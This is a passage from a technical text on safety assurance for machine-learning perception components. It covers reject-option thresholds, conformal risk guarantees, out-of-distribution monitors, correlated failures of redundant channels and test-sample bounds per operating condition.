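| Total | 9,800 | 200 | 10,000 |

The filter lowers the error rate among accepted outputs, known as the selective risk, from 2% to 0.5%. It accepts 90% of all outputs (its coverage) and 91% of correct outputs (its retention). It rejects more than five correct outputs for every wrong one it rejects.

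An accepted wrong output is usually the most hazardous outcome, because the rest of the system relies on it. Withholding a correct output can also be dangerous. If a car's filter withholds a correct detection of a pedestrian, the pedestrian disappears from the planner's list, and the planner may have no indication that anything is missing. Withholding a wrong output helps if the detector reported an object that does not exist, but if it only misplaced the box around a real pedestrian, withholding the output leaves the planner with no box for that pedestrian.

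*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring a monitor by its safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost. In the example, these roughly correspond to the 155 wrong outputs caught, the 45 missed and the 845 correct outputs lost.

Abstention therefore reduces wrong outputs but introduces missing ones, which are a separate failure state. The filter lowers the probability of a wrong output from 0.02 to 0.0045 per demand and adds a 0.1 probability of a missing output. The selective risk of 0.005 applies only after the filter has accepted an output, so it belongs on a later branch of an event tree and would be slightly too high as a probability per demand.

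Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missing output does compared with a wrong one. If it does a tenth as much, the filter reduces total harm from the equivalent of 200 wrong outputs to 145. If it does a fifth as much, total harm rises to 245. The filter makes no difference to total harm when a missing output does 15.5% as much harm as a wrong one, because 15.5% of the withheld outputs were wrong.

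Objects that the detector never reports have no score, so they still need a separate failure probability.

### Calibration and ranking

A score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency of correct outputs, so that 90% of outputs with a score of 0.9 are correct. A calibrated score can still be useless for abstention. If a component is correct 98% of the time and gives every output a score of 0.98, it is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its correct outputs from its incorrect ones.

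Squaring every score of a calibrated model ruins its calibration but keeps its outputs in the same order. A threshold of 0.81 then accepts exactly the outputs that a threshold of 0.9 accepted before. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues note in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) that an accurate ranking is often enough for rejection. An analyst can measure the error rate among accepted outputs directly, without interpreting the scores as probabilities.

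The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is a common measure of how well a score ranks correct outputs above wrong ones. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

The risk-coverage curve is more informative for a risk model because it shows the selective risk at every coverage as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. For example, if the score of the component with log-uniform error rates between 0.01% and 100% ranks demands perfectly by their local error rate, the selective risk is 0.21% at 50% coverage, 1.4% at 75% and 10.9% at 100%.

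*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) describes the area under this curve as a popular summary, but the area weights all coverage levels equally. A low selective risk at 20% coverage is irrelevant for a vehicle that needs an answer on 95% of demands.

### Chow's rule

In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out where to put the threshold when the probability of error is known. The system should withhold an output when the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of withholding. If a wrong output costs 1 and a withheld one costs c, *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the rule as

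withhold if the highest class probability ≤ 1 − c

With c = 0.2, the system needs a probability above 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that it makes no difference whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96. The estimate only has to be on the correct side of the threshold.

Chow's rule applies to each output separately, which makes it stricter than comparing totals. In the example with 10,000 outputs, the filter was better than no filter at c = 0.1, because 15.5% of the withheld outputs were wrong. But some of the withheld outputs probably had an error probability of only 5%, and under the rule the system should have accepted those.

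Engineers often cannot assign a cost to a missing output, but they may find it easier to set a maximum selective risk or a minimum coverage. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) prove in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that all three formulations lead to the same kind of rule, a threshold on the probability of error (or, more generally, on the expected loss). For the log-uniform component, a withholding cost of 0.1 means withholding outputs when the local error rate exceeds 10%, which gives 75% coverage and a selective risk of 1.4%. An engineer who asked for the lowest risk at 75% coverage, or the highest coverage at 1.4% risk, would arrive at the same threshold.

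This result relies on correct probabilities, or at least a correct ranking. According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and separate thresholds for each class can do better. For example, if a model is overconfident about cyclists but not about cars, it needs a stricter threshold for cyclists.

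### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

A threshold chosen on test data can look better than it is. If engineers try 100 thresholds and keep the most lenient one that stays within the limit, that threshold may have passed by luck. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by treating the choice as a series of hypothesis tests.

Engineers first set a list of candidate thresholds, a limit α on the selective risk, and a tolerable probability δ of accepting a threshold whose true risk exceeds α. They then run the component on calibration data, which are labelled examples not used for training. For each candidate, they calculate a p-value, an upper bound on the probability of seeing so few errors if the true risk exceeded α. A small p-value is evidence that the candidate meets the limit.

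Because they run many tests, they have to correct for luck. The simplest correction divides δ by the number of candidates, so 100 candidates and δ = 5% require a p-value of at most 0.0005. Alternatively, they can test the candidates in a fixed order, usually from strict to lenient, and stop at the first failure. Each test can then use the full 5%. Either way, the result is

Pr(true risk of the chosen threshold ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

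A candidate threshold with 45 errors among 9,000 accepted outputs has a measured risk of 0.5%. At δ = 5%, it would pass for a risk limit of 0.65% but not for 0.6%. The method does not require a calibrated score, but if the score is poor, few or no thresholds pass.

Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced, gives a weaker guarantee with a simpler calculation. For a loss between 0 and 1, such as the share of objects missed in an image, engineers choose the least cautious setting for which

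n/(n + 1) × (average loss on n calibration examples) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

With 999 examples and a limit of 1%, the measured average can be at most about 0.9%. The guarantee is that the expected loss on the next example is at most α, averaged over all the calibration sets the engineers might have drawn, so the one threshold they install can still exceed the limit. In an experiment on medical images, the limit was 10% of tumour pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the measured share averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results were roughly normal, about 45% of them were above the limit. The guarantee from *Learn then Test* is more suitable for a fault tree for one particular component.

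Conformal risk control also requires a loss that never rises as the setting becomes more cautious, but selective risk can rise. If a filter accepts ten outputs, one of them wrong, and a stricter threshold removes a correct one, the risk rises from 10% to about 11%. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the method to such cases, with a guarantee that is looser by an amount that depends on how far the chosen threshold moves when one calibration example is left out.

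All these guarantees assume that the inputs during operation resemble the calibration data. Selective risk is an average over a mix of inputs, so a component that meets its limit on one route may exceed it on a foggier one.

Engineers can sometimes correct for a changed mix of inputs by reweighting the calibration examples. This works for covariate shift, where some inputs become more or less common but the relation between inputs and correct labels stays the same (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*). If fog makes up 1% of the calibration data and 20% of use, each foggy example gets a weight of 20. But 5,000 calibration examples would include only about 50 from fog, and the result would depend heavily on them. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) warns that large weights may require larger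 calibration samples, and that capping the weights generally introduces bias.

### Out-of-distribution monitors and uncertainty wrappers

A model may be very confident about an input unlike anything in its training data. Hendrickx and colleagues therefore distinguish ambiguity rejection, for inputs that the model cannot classify reliably, from novelty rejection, for inputs far from the training examples. Most classifiers learn to tell classes apart but not how common an input is, so their confidence scores are better suited to ambiguity rejection than to novelty rejection.

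Out-of-distribution monitors look for novel inputs. Some compare the input with the training data, and others examine the network's internal activations. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them from monitors that check whether the system is inside its operational design domain (ODD), and from out-of-model-scope monitors, which look for inputs on which the particular model will fail.

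Hodge and colleagues use traffic signs to show why the distinction matters. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the training data may contain too few images of it. The model may also fail to learn a sign that was in the training data. A map could reveal the first problem and a novelty monitor the second, but neither would necessarily reveal the third.

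In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that detecting novel inputs very well can give a false impression of safety. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 inputs in the earlier example are novel, and the model gets 450 of them right. A perfect novelty monitor withholds all 500 outputs but catches only 50 of the 200 errors. The error rate among accepted outputs is still 1.6%, compared with 0.5% for the confidence threshold. Such a monitor is most useful when novel inputs cause a large share of the errors.

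*Learn then Test* can limit how often a novelty monitor rejects familiar inputs. In one experiment on small photographs in ten classes, the limit was 5%, and the monitor recognised more than 99% of images from another dataset as novel. The method guarantees only the limit on false rejections. The 99% was measured on one kind of novelty, and a sensor fault or an unusual vehicle might be much harder to recognise.

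Uncertainty wrappers estimate an error probability from outside the model. They separate three sources of uncertainty: how well the model fits, the quality of the current input, and whether the model is being used within its intended scope (*A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, 2022). A decision tree divides inputs by factors such as rain or blur, and each leaf has its own error estimate. A second model estimates the probability that the component is out of scope, for example from a vehicle's GPS position.

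If the leaf gives an error probability of 2% and the scope model gives a 1% chance of being out of scope, counting every out-of-scope output as wrong yields a cautious combined error probability of 1 − 0.98 × 0.99, or about 3%.

A leaf is already close to a reliability state, because it combines a recognisable condition with a failure probability. As with other bands, though, a slight increase in rain can move an input into another leaf and change the estimate abruptly. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) extends the method to outputs that combine several measurements from one source, which suits a sign reader that sees the same sign in a dozen images. Most earlier applications were in vehicles, but *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) applies the method to numerical medical data, where the model's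 own error rate is much lower.

Salvi and colleagues take a similar approach with readable rules. Their monitor groups conditions around typical examples and records the share of errors in each group. One such example might be clear weather on a city street by day with a given image contrast. Engineers can use these groups to specify where the detector is reliable and to warn the vehicle during operation. In their benchmark, the monitor improved safety more than other recent monitors did while maintaining availability. But unlike a confidence score, it needs labels or sensors for the weather and the scene.

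### Carrying a threshold into rain and to longer distances

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested whether a threshold chosen in one condition still works in another. They used PointPillars, the lidar detector from the stopped-car studies, and two public datasets of recorded driving, KITTI and nuScenes. For each dataset, they trained four copies of the network from different random starting points. A detection counted only if at least three copies found the car.

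Patel and Jung calculated two uncertainty scores for each detection. The spatial score rises as the copies disagree more about the position and size of the box. The existence score rises as the copies become less confident that there is a car. In both cases, the filter accepts detections that score below a threshold. They chose each threshold with *Learn then Test* at δ = 5% to limit the share of accepted detections that are wrong.

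Patel and Jung then applied thresholds selected in one condition to another, in both directions between near and far distance, clear weather and rain, and the two datasets. The confidence interval for the share of wrong detections in the new condition could fall entirely within the limit, entirely above it, or across it, which left the result undecided. They compared distances separately on each dataset, which brought the total to eight transfers. Two scores, three limits (1%, 5% and 10%) and five random divisions of the data made 240 tests. They also tried limits of 0.1% and 0.01%, but had too little data to select any threshold for them. The 1% limit and these two smaller ones were performance targets, while the 5% and 10% limits were exploratory.

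With each frame counted as an independent unit, 168 of the 240 tests were decisive. At the 1% limit, the spatial threshold from nuScenes failed on KITTI in all five divisions of the data. Two of the distance transfers failed in some divisions, and none of the weather transfers failed in any. At the 10% limit, thresholds moved to far distance or into rain failed in at least four of five divisions for at least one score. Thresholds moved in the opposite directions always passed.

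Frames from one recording are not independent, however. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead, only 5 of the 240 tests were decisive, all of them passes at the 10% limit on nuScenes. A 1% limit requires at least 299 independent recordings without an error just to select a threshold, and the nuScenes validation set has 150. The failures in rain and at far distance are therefore informative but not established at the stated error probability. When Patel and Jung repeated the frame count with each whole recording assigned to either selection or testing, the consistent failures remained, so overlap between the two sets does not explain them.

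Even the transferred thresholds that met the 1% limit kept at most 29% of correct detections. The strict limit was the main cause, because thresholds selected in the new condition kept a median of at most 33%. These percentages also exclude cars that the detector missed. On nuScenes, the detector found only 40% of the annotated cars before any threshold was applied, so keeping 29% of those detections would leave the planner with about 12% of the cars.

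Patel and Jung average errors over all frames, which makes an almost useless threshold look safe. A frame with no accepted detections counts as having no errors. If only 0.8% of frames have accepted detections, the average cannot exceed 0.8%, even if every accepted detection is wrong. They therefore report retention with every pass and recommend a second target for missed objects. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) avoids the extreme case by assigning infinite risk to a filter that rejects everything, so that it can never pass.

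The rain results also show that a good ranking is not enough. The table lists four transfers after which thresholds failed in at least some tests.

| Transfer and score | AUROC | Share of all detections that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI, spatial | 0.915 → 0.845 | 34% → 76% |
| Near to far, nuScenes, spatial | 0.729 → 0.655 | 19% → 51% |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes, existence | 0.844 → 0.856 | 33% → 42% |
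| nuScenes to KITTI, spatial | 0.749 → 0.905 | 35% → 55% |

The score separated correct detections from wrong ones less well at longer distances, as shown by a lower AUROC. AUROC did not fall in rain, but the average share of accepted detections in a frame that were wrong rose from 9% to 17% at the threshold chosen for the 10% limit.

Part of the explanation is simple arithmetic. With all accepted detections pooled, 12% were wrong in clear weather. This means that the filter was about 0.28 times as likely to accept a wrong detection as a correct one. If this ratio stays the same while wrong detections increase from 33% to 42%, the share among accepted detections becomes

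0.42 × 0.28 / (0.42 × 0.28 + 0.58) ≈ 0.17

which matches the pooled share that Patel and Jung measured in rain. The per-frame average rose more steeply because the wrong detections were also spread differently over the frames. AUROC does not depend on how common wrong detections are, so it cannot reveal either change.

Between the datasets, the separation improved but the scores fell. The same threshold let through about 25% of wrong detections on KITTI, compared with 8% on nuScenes. The detector also changed between the datasets, so this result is better evidence about reusing a threshold after retraining than about driving in a new location.

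The rain comparison relies on only 24 rainy scenes, which also differed from the clear ones in location and traffic, so Patel and Jung do not claim that rain caused the errors. Their results are also specific to one detector design, which received only about half the usual training on nuScenes. Still, the results clearly show that a threshold can be unsafe to reuse even when AUROC is stable.

The number of withheld outputs would be only a weak warning sign in such rain. The typical existence scores of correct and wrong detections changed by at most 0.03, so the filter would withhold more outputs mainly because more detections were wrong. Patel and Jung leave open whether monitoring the scores could detect these changes during operation.

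### Other evidence from changed conditions

Studies outside lidar detection have found similar problems. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) tested selective classifiers on images with five levels of artificial corruption and on tissue images from a hospital that had supplied no training data. As the shift grew, the classifiers' accuracy at each coverage fell further below what a perfect ranking would achieve. Their ranking got worse, as it did at long distances in Patel and Jung's tests.

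*Available Guardrails* (2026) examined CLINC, a dataset of user requests, some of them outside the system's scope. When out-of-scope requests rose to 30% of traffic and the threshold stayed the same, the share of accepted answers that were correct fell to 75.3%. Reweighting with the exact new proportions restored it to 93.5%, but coverage dropped to 45.5%. An operator would rarely know the exact proportions, and using estimates gave higher coverage but lower accuracy.

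A change in the error rate for otherwise similar inputs was harder to handle, because the inputs did not differ in a way that reweighting could correct for. After a 5% shift, recalibrating on newly labelled data restored accuracy to 91.3% but roughly halved coverage. After a 10% shift, the recalibrated system withheld every output. Monitoring was also slow, with a detection rate of only 11.3% within 2,000 checks after a 2.5% shift. A state indicator this slow cannot prevent the system from accepting wrong outputs before the shift is detected.

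*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports a more favourable result. A model answered questions about videos from either 18 frames or 6. With a threshold chosen using 18 frames, the error rate among accepted answers was 9.4% with 18 frames and 9.3% with 6, while coverage fell from 63.7% to 53.7%. Abstention worked as it should, since the model answered less often when it had less information but stayed about as accurate. However, the 6-frame error rate is based on only about 15 errors among 161 accepted answers, so the true rate could be anywhere from 5% to 15%. Removing frames also takes away information in a controlled way, which is a milder test than a new city or a dirty lens.

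### The best case for confidence-based states

Operating conditions alone cannot replace a confidence score. In the same fog, one pedestrian may stand out against a dark wall while another is barely visible. A "fog" state gives both the same failure probability, whereas a good score distinguishes them and needs no weather sensor. Franc and colleagues showed that if the score ranks outputs correctly by their probability of error, no other filter with the same coverage can achieve a lower selective risk.

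Confidence scores are better state indicators when combined with operating conditions. One option is to set a separate threshold for each condition, but the vehicle must then know which condition it is in. It can get the distance from the detected box, but it needs a separate signal for rain, and errors in that signal add to the risk. The other option is to use a common threshold that passes *Learn then Test* in every condition, with δ divided by the number of conditions. For near and far distances, Patel and Jung found that a common threshold never failed, although some tests were undecided. At near distance, it kept fewer correct detections than a threshold selected for that distance.

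With either option, the risk model needs the coverage and selective risk for each condition:

Pr(wrong output) = Σ over conditions (share of demands × coverage × selective risk)

Pr(missing output) = Σ over conditions (share of demands × (1 − coverage))

Suppose that in clear weather, which accounts for 97% of demands, coverage is 95% and selective risk is 0.3%. In fog, which accounts for the other 3%, coverage is 40% and selective risk is 2%. Overall, the probability per demand is then 0.0030 for a wrong output and 0.067 for a missing one. Fog accounts for only 8% of the wrong outputs but 27% of the missing ones, so most of the remaining risk from fog may depend on what the vehicle does when an output is missing.

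## Dividing the operating domain into conditions

A risk model can also define reliability states by circumstances, such as rain, glare or a distance of more than 50 metres. The analyst divides the operational design domain into operating conditions and gives the component one failure probability in each. They can estimate how often fog occurs from weather records, but have to run the component to find out how often it gives a low confidence score. Choosing the number of conditions is difficult because a finer division shows more accurately when components fail together, but every condition needs its own test data.

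### What a finer division changes

Suppose a pedestrian detector fails on 1% of demands in clear weather and on 30% in fog. If 90% of demands occur in clear weather and 10% in fog, the detector's overall failure probability is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.039. A car with two such detectors in separate channels fails to brake only if both miss the pedestrian. The table assumes that the channels fail independently within each condition.

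| Conditions | One channel fails | Both channels fail |
|---|---|---|
| All weather together | 0.039 | 0.039² = 0.0015 |
| Clear; fog | 0.039 | 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.3² = 0.0091 |
| Clear; thin fog (8% of demands, failure probability 0.2); thick fog (2%, 0.7) | 0.039 | 0.0131 |

As in the earlier fog example, regrouping the demands leaves the figure for one channel unchanged but raises the figure for both channels together, here almost ninefold.

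For a single channel, a finer division helps only if the operational profile changes or the vehicle reacts differently to each condition. Patel and Jung point out the related advantage that a component that stays within a limit in every condition also stays within it for every mix of those conditions, provided the inputs within each condition do not change. This does not hold for their near and far distances, because one lidar frame can contain cars at both.

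### Why channels fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained this effect for conventional programs. Engineers had hoped that programs written by separate teams would fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee imagined all the programs that programmers might write for one specification, and defined θ(x) as the share of them that fail on input x. Later authors call θ the difficulty of the input. Two programs drawn independently from this population both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over the inputs that occur in use, this gives

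Pr(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the result for independent failures, and the second is the variance of difficulty. Eckhardt and Lee proved that the programs fail independently overall only if θ is the same for almost all inputs.

In the example with clear weather and fog, the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 × (0.3 − 0.01)² = 0.0076. Adding 0.0015 gives the 0.0091 in the table. There is also a simple formula for what each further split adds. If a condition accounts for a share w of all demands, and the analyst divides it into parts with proportions a and 1 − a whose failure probabilities differ by d, the estimate for both channels rises by

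w × a(1 − a) × d²

For fog this is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5² = 0.004. The formula never gives a negative number, so when the same inputs are difficult for both channels, a finer division can raise the estimate but not lower it. Difficulty also varies within thick fog, for instance with the colour of people's clothes, so even 0.0131 is probably too low.

*The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) describes a similar model for hardware, which Hughes published in 1987. If one of two pumps fails to start, the environment is probably stressful, so the other pump is more likely to fail too. The probability that the second channel fails when the first has failed is E[θ] + Var(θ)/E[θ]. For the detectors, this probability is 23% with two conditions and 34% with three, compared with 3.9% for independent channels. Fault-tree analysts often express such dependence as a β-factor,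 the probability that a failure in one channel comes with a common-cause failure in the others. Littlewood cites hardware values between 0.07 and 0.4. A β-factor from the fog example would be valid for only one operational profile, because it depends on the share of fog.

Redundancy can even make failure more likely in the worst conditions. With three channels and a majority vote, the system fails with probability 3θ² − 2θ³. In thick fog this is 0.78, compared with 0.7 for a single channel. Over all weather, the vote still reduces the probability of failure from 0.039 to 0.024.

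Experiments with conventional software support the theory. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reviews a study by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million test cases. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Systems that took a majority vote of three versions were still about ten times as reliable, on average, as single versions, but some were less reliable than some single versions.

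*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) reports that deployed models also fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. It tests a simple explanation in which some inputs are hard for every model and the rest are easy, like fog and clear weather in the example. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026), allowing for the difficulty of each question greatly reduced the apparent correlation between language models and sometimes made it slightly negative. How correlated two models appear therefore depends partly on how finely the analyst divides the inputs.

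The theory describes an average over many possible programs, but a car contains one particular pair. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini warn that θ is unlikely to be measurable for a new project, because measuring it would take many independently written programs. This should be easier for neural networks, since training ten copies costs much less than hiring ten teams, although copies with the same design and training data will vary less than separate designs.

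Engineers can also run a particular pair of channels on the same recordings and count the joint failures. The three-condition model predicts about 13 in 1,000 encounters. A count of 25 would suggest that the channels are not independent within the conditions. The division into conditions remains useful for predicting joint failures on a route with a different mix of weather.

### Channels with different weaknesses

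Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to programs that teams develop with deliberately different methods. Each channel then has its own difficulty function, and the variance becomes a covariance:

Pr(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Suppose a radar replaces the second camera and fails on 4% of demands in clear weather and 3% in fog. Its average failure probability is also 0.039, but the probability that both channels fail together is now 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.03 = 0.0013. This is slightly less than if the channels were independent and about a seventh of the probability for two cameras, because the radar does not share the camera's weakness in fog.

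The division must therefore cover conditions that are difficult for either sensor. An analyst who divided the domain only by fog might conclude that a camera and a radar complement each other and overlook heavy rain that impairs both.

### How many tests each condition needs

If a component fails on each demand with probability p, it completes n independent demands without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want to show that p is below a limit L have to make it unlikely that a component at or above the limit passes by luck. The component with the best chance is one exactly at the limit, which passes with probability (1 − L)ⁿ. If this probability may be at most δ, the number of demands must satisfy

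n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − L)

This is the zero-failure bound. For a limit L of 0.001 and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), it gives 2,995 demands. The rule of three approximates the bound at 95% confidence as 3/L. At 99% confidence, the number rises to about 4,600, or 46,000 for a limit of 0.0001. According to Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, engineers completed such a test for the protection system at the Sizewell nuclear power station.

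The bound of 2,995 demands is a minimum, because one failure during the test raises the requirement to about 4,700. Even a component with half the permitted failure probability has a 22% chance of completing 2,995 demands without a failure.

These numbers grow quickly when an analyst combines several features. In the stop-sign use case, Hawkins lists four levels each for rain, fog and glare, and three each for ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign, which makes 1,728 combinations. Hawkins asks for data on every viable combination but does not say how many are viable. If all were, showing a failure probability below 0.001 in each, with 95% confidence in each result separately, would take about 5.2 million failure-free demands in total. For 95% confidence in all 1,728 results together, testers could divide δ by 1,728, which raises the total to about 18 million.

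The use case has about 52,000 images, or 30 per combination, spread over 43 classes of sign. Developers set aside a fifth of the images for internal testing, which leaves about six per combination. If the detector doesn't fail on any of the six, developers can conclude only that its failure probability is below 39%. There were too few images of heavy rain, so developers created synthetic ones. These can reveal weaknesses, but they count towards the bound only if the detector fails on them about as often as it does in real rain.

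Testers run out of weather recordings even sooner when they count each whole recording as one independent unit. Patel and Jung had only 9 to 12 rainy scenes for selecting a threshold and another 9 to 12 for testing it, but even a 10% limit on the failure rate requires 29 scenes without a failure. They recommend calculating the minimum for each condition before recording begins. Testers can then record rare conditions more often than they occur in use, as long as they weight the results by the operational profile afterwards.

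An analyst who needs only the overall failure probability of one channel can avoid most of this effort. If testers draw 2,995 demands at random from the operational profile and see no failures, they have shown that the overall failure probability is below 0.001, however many conditions those demands cover. But only about 60 of the demands would come from thick fog, which is enough to show only that the failure probability in thick fog is below 5%.

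Adding up separate bounds for each condition would waste much of this evidence. Out of N failure-free demands, a condition with share w receives about wN, so its bound is 3/(wN). Multiplying that bound by w gives 3/N, so every condition adds the same amount to the total, however rare it is. Dividing the domain into ten conditions therefore makes the total bound ten times as high as leaving it undivided, for the same component and data.

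### Summing over perception conditions

Salay and colleagues use this kind of sum in their study of a vehicle approaching a stopped car. They divide the approaches by "perception-only" conditions, which make misses more likely without restricting how the vehicle drives. Analysts find candidate conditions by examining what could disturb the perception system, make sure the conditions do not overlap, and assign everything else to a nominal condition. They then estimate how often each condition occurs, for example using weather service data for rain or sales statistics for car colours.

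The case study has one special condition, crowded scenes with more than ten objects within 40 metres. These made up 3.5% of the data, or between 2.7% and 4.3% allowing for sampling error. The sum uses the upper limit for both conditions, 4.3% for crowded scenes and 97.3% for ordinary ones, which is cautious because the shares total 101.6%.

Crowded scenes account for most of the resulting bound, mainly because so few frames show them. If the analyst pooled the 67 crowded frames with the 1,479 ordinary ones, the same formulas would give a failure probability of about 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ per approach, a tenth of the published bound. But the analyst would then be assuming that crowded scenes are no harder than ordinary ones. The published bound is higher because it allows for the possibility that the detector did well on the 67 crowded frames by chance.

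The method has a flaw when a condition contains no observed failures. Salay and colleagues calculate the margin as z√(m(1 − m)/N), where m is the observed miss rate, N is the number of frames and z depends on the confidence level. If m is zero, so is the margin. If the detector had found the car in all 67 crowded frames, crowded scenes would have added nothing to the estimated risk. The zero-failure bound avoids this, and would put the upper limit on the miss rate at 6.6% with 99% confidence.

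### Thousands of small cells

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, divide the input space itself, without naming any conditions. Their example is a public challenge from Siemens Mobility, in which a model sorts points in a square into two classes, which could stand for red and green traffic lights. The method has four steps:

1. Measure the smallest distance between two points with different labels, here 0.004013, and choose cells slightly smaller than that. With sides of 0.004, the square contains 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells, and each should have a single correct label.
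2. Estimate how often inputs fall into each cell by replacing every observed point with a small bump and adding up the bumps. This gives the operational profile.
3. Draw random points in each cell, run the model on them, and count the wrong answers.
4. Multiply each cell's error rate by its share of inputs, add the results, and calculate an upper bound from the combined uncertainty.

One labelled point provides the correct answer for a whole cell, so testers can check many inputs without labelling each one. A cell found to contain points with different labels gets a cautious error rate of 1.

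For cells without labelled points, Zhao and colleagues take the model's majority answer as correct, assuming that the model does better than random guessing in every cell. If the model misclassifies a whole cell, the method records an error rate of 0 when the true rate is 1. This mistake is most likely in regions with little data, where a learned model is also most likely to be wrong.

They also assume that errors in the estimates for different cells are independent. If they are, and each of the 62,500 cells has equal weight and a standard error of 0.05, the standard error of the total is only 0.0002 because the errors average out. If one mistaken assumption pushes all the estimates in the same direction, the standard error of the total could be as large as 0.05.

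Small cells are also impractical for raw images. Three dimensions with 250 steps each produce 15.6 million cells, and a camera image has many thousands of dimensions. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) adapts the method to larger problems and applies it to simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle. It adds a hazard analysis and a fault tree to determine how low the component's failure probability has to be.

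### Updating conditions from field data

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose collecting the evidence during operation, for example while a new component runs in the background without controlling the vehicle. They combine features such as weather and time of day into situations and assume that the failure probability is roughly constant within each. Every situation starts with one fictitious success and one fictitious failure. After s failures in n demands, the estimated failure probability is

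(s + 1)/(n + 2)

They tested the framework with a YOLOv12 detector on street images from the BDD100K dataset, counting each person in an image as one demand.

| Situation | People | Detected | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 24,650 | 16,101 | 0.653 |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 0.650 |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 0.581 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 0.250 |

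The overall rate hides a severe weakness in fog. Even with only 22 people, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate in fog is about 8% to 45%, well below the rate in clear weather. The correct interval may be wider, because several of the 22 people may appear in the same image.

If the system is unsure which situation applies, the framework divides the evidence among the possible situations. With an 80% probability of rain, a failure counts as 0.8 failures in rain and 0.2 in dry weather. Assigning evidence to the wrong situation can badly distort the estimates. If 1% of the people from clear daytime images were assigned to the fog group, the estimated detection rate for fog would double to 0.51. By Herd and colleagues' formula, the uncertainty for fog would also fall from 0.083 to 0.030, so the wrong estimate would look better supported. This example counts against their argument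 that such mistakes mainly blur the differences between situations and do not create false confidence.

The fictitious failures matter most when the operating domain is divided into many situations. After 3,000 demands without a failure, a single situation has an estimated failure probability of 0.0003. If the same demands are split evenly among 100 situations, each situation has only 30 demands, and the estimate rises to 0.031 for each situation and for the component as a whole. The starting assumption is mild for one situation because it adds only one fictitious failure, but across 1,728 situations it adds 1,728.

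### Borrowing evidence from other conditions

A hierarchical Bayesian model is a compromise between separate estimates and a single pooled one. It treats the failure probabilities of the conditions as draws from a common distribution, whose mean m and strength k it estimates from all the data. If this is a beta distribution, the estimate for a condition with s failures in n demands is

(s + km)/(n + k)

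Partial pooling starts each condition's estimate with the equivalent of k demands at the average failure probability. k is large if the conditions turn out to be similar, which keeps estimates for conditions with little data close to the average, and small if they differ widely, so that each estimate depends mostly on the condition's own data.

With m = 0.04 and k = 50, a condition with no failures in 30 demands has an estimate of 0.025. That is sensible if the condition is much like the others, but the estimate for a dangerous condition with few demands would also move towards the average. Thick fog with 7 failures in 10 demands would get an estimate of 0.15, compared with 0.59 if k were 2.

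The formula assumes that the analyst has no prior reason to expect one condition to be worse than another, which is plainly untrue of thick fog. The model can instead predict each condition's mean from its features. For the stop-sign use case, a baseline plus one effect for each level of the six features beyond the baseline would cover all 1,728 combinations with only 16 parameters. Adding a term for each combination lets the data override the prediction where there is enough evidence. Without that evidence, the model cannot reveal an interaction, such as low sun on a wet road being far worse than either alone.

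Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less prior knowledge. The analyst states only a confidence c that the failure probability is at most some small value ε, and the method then assumes the least favourable distribution that agrees with this statement. After n failure-free demands, the confidence that the failure probability is at most L, where L is larger than ε, is at least

c(1 − ε)ⁿ / [c(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − c)(1 − L)ⁿ]

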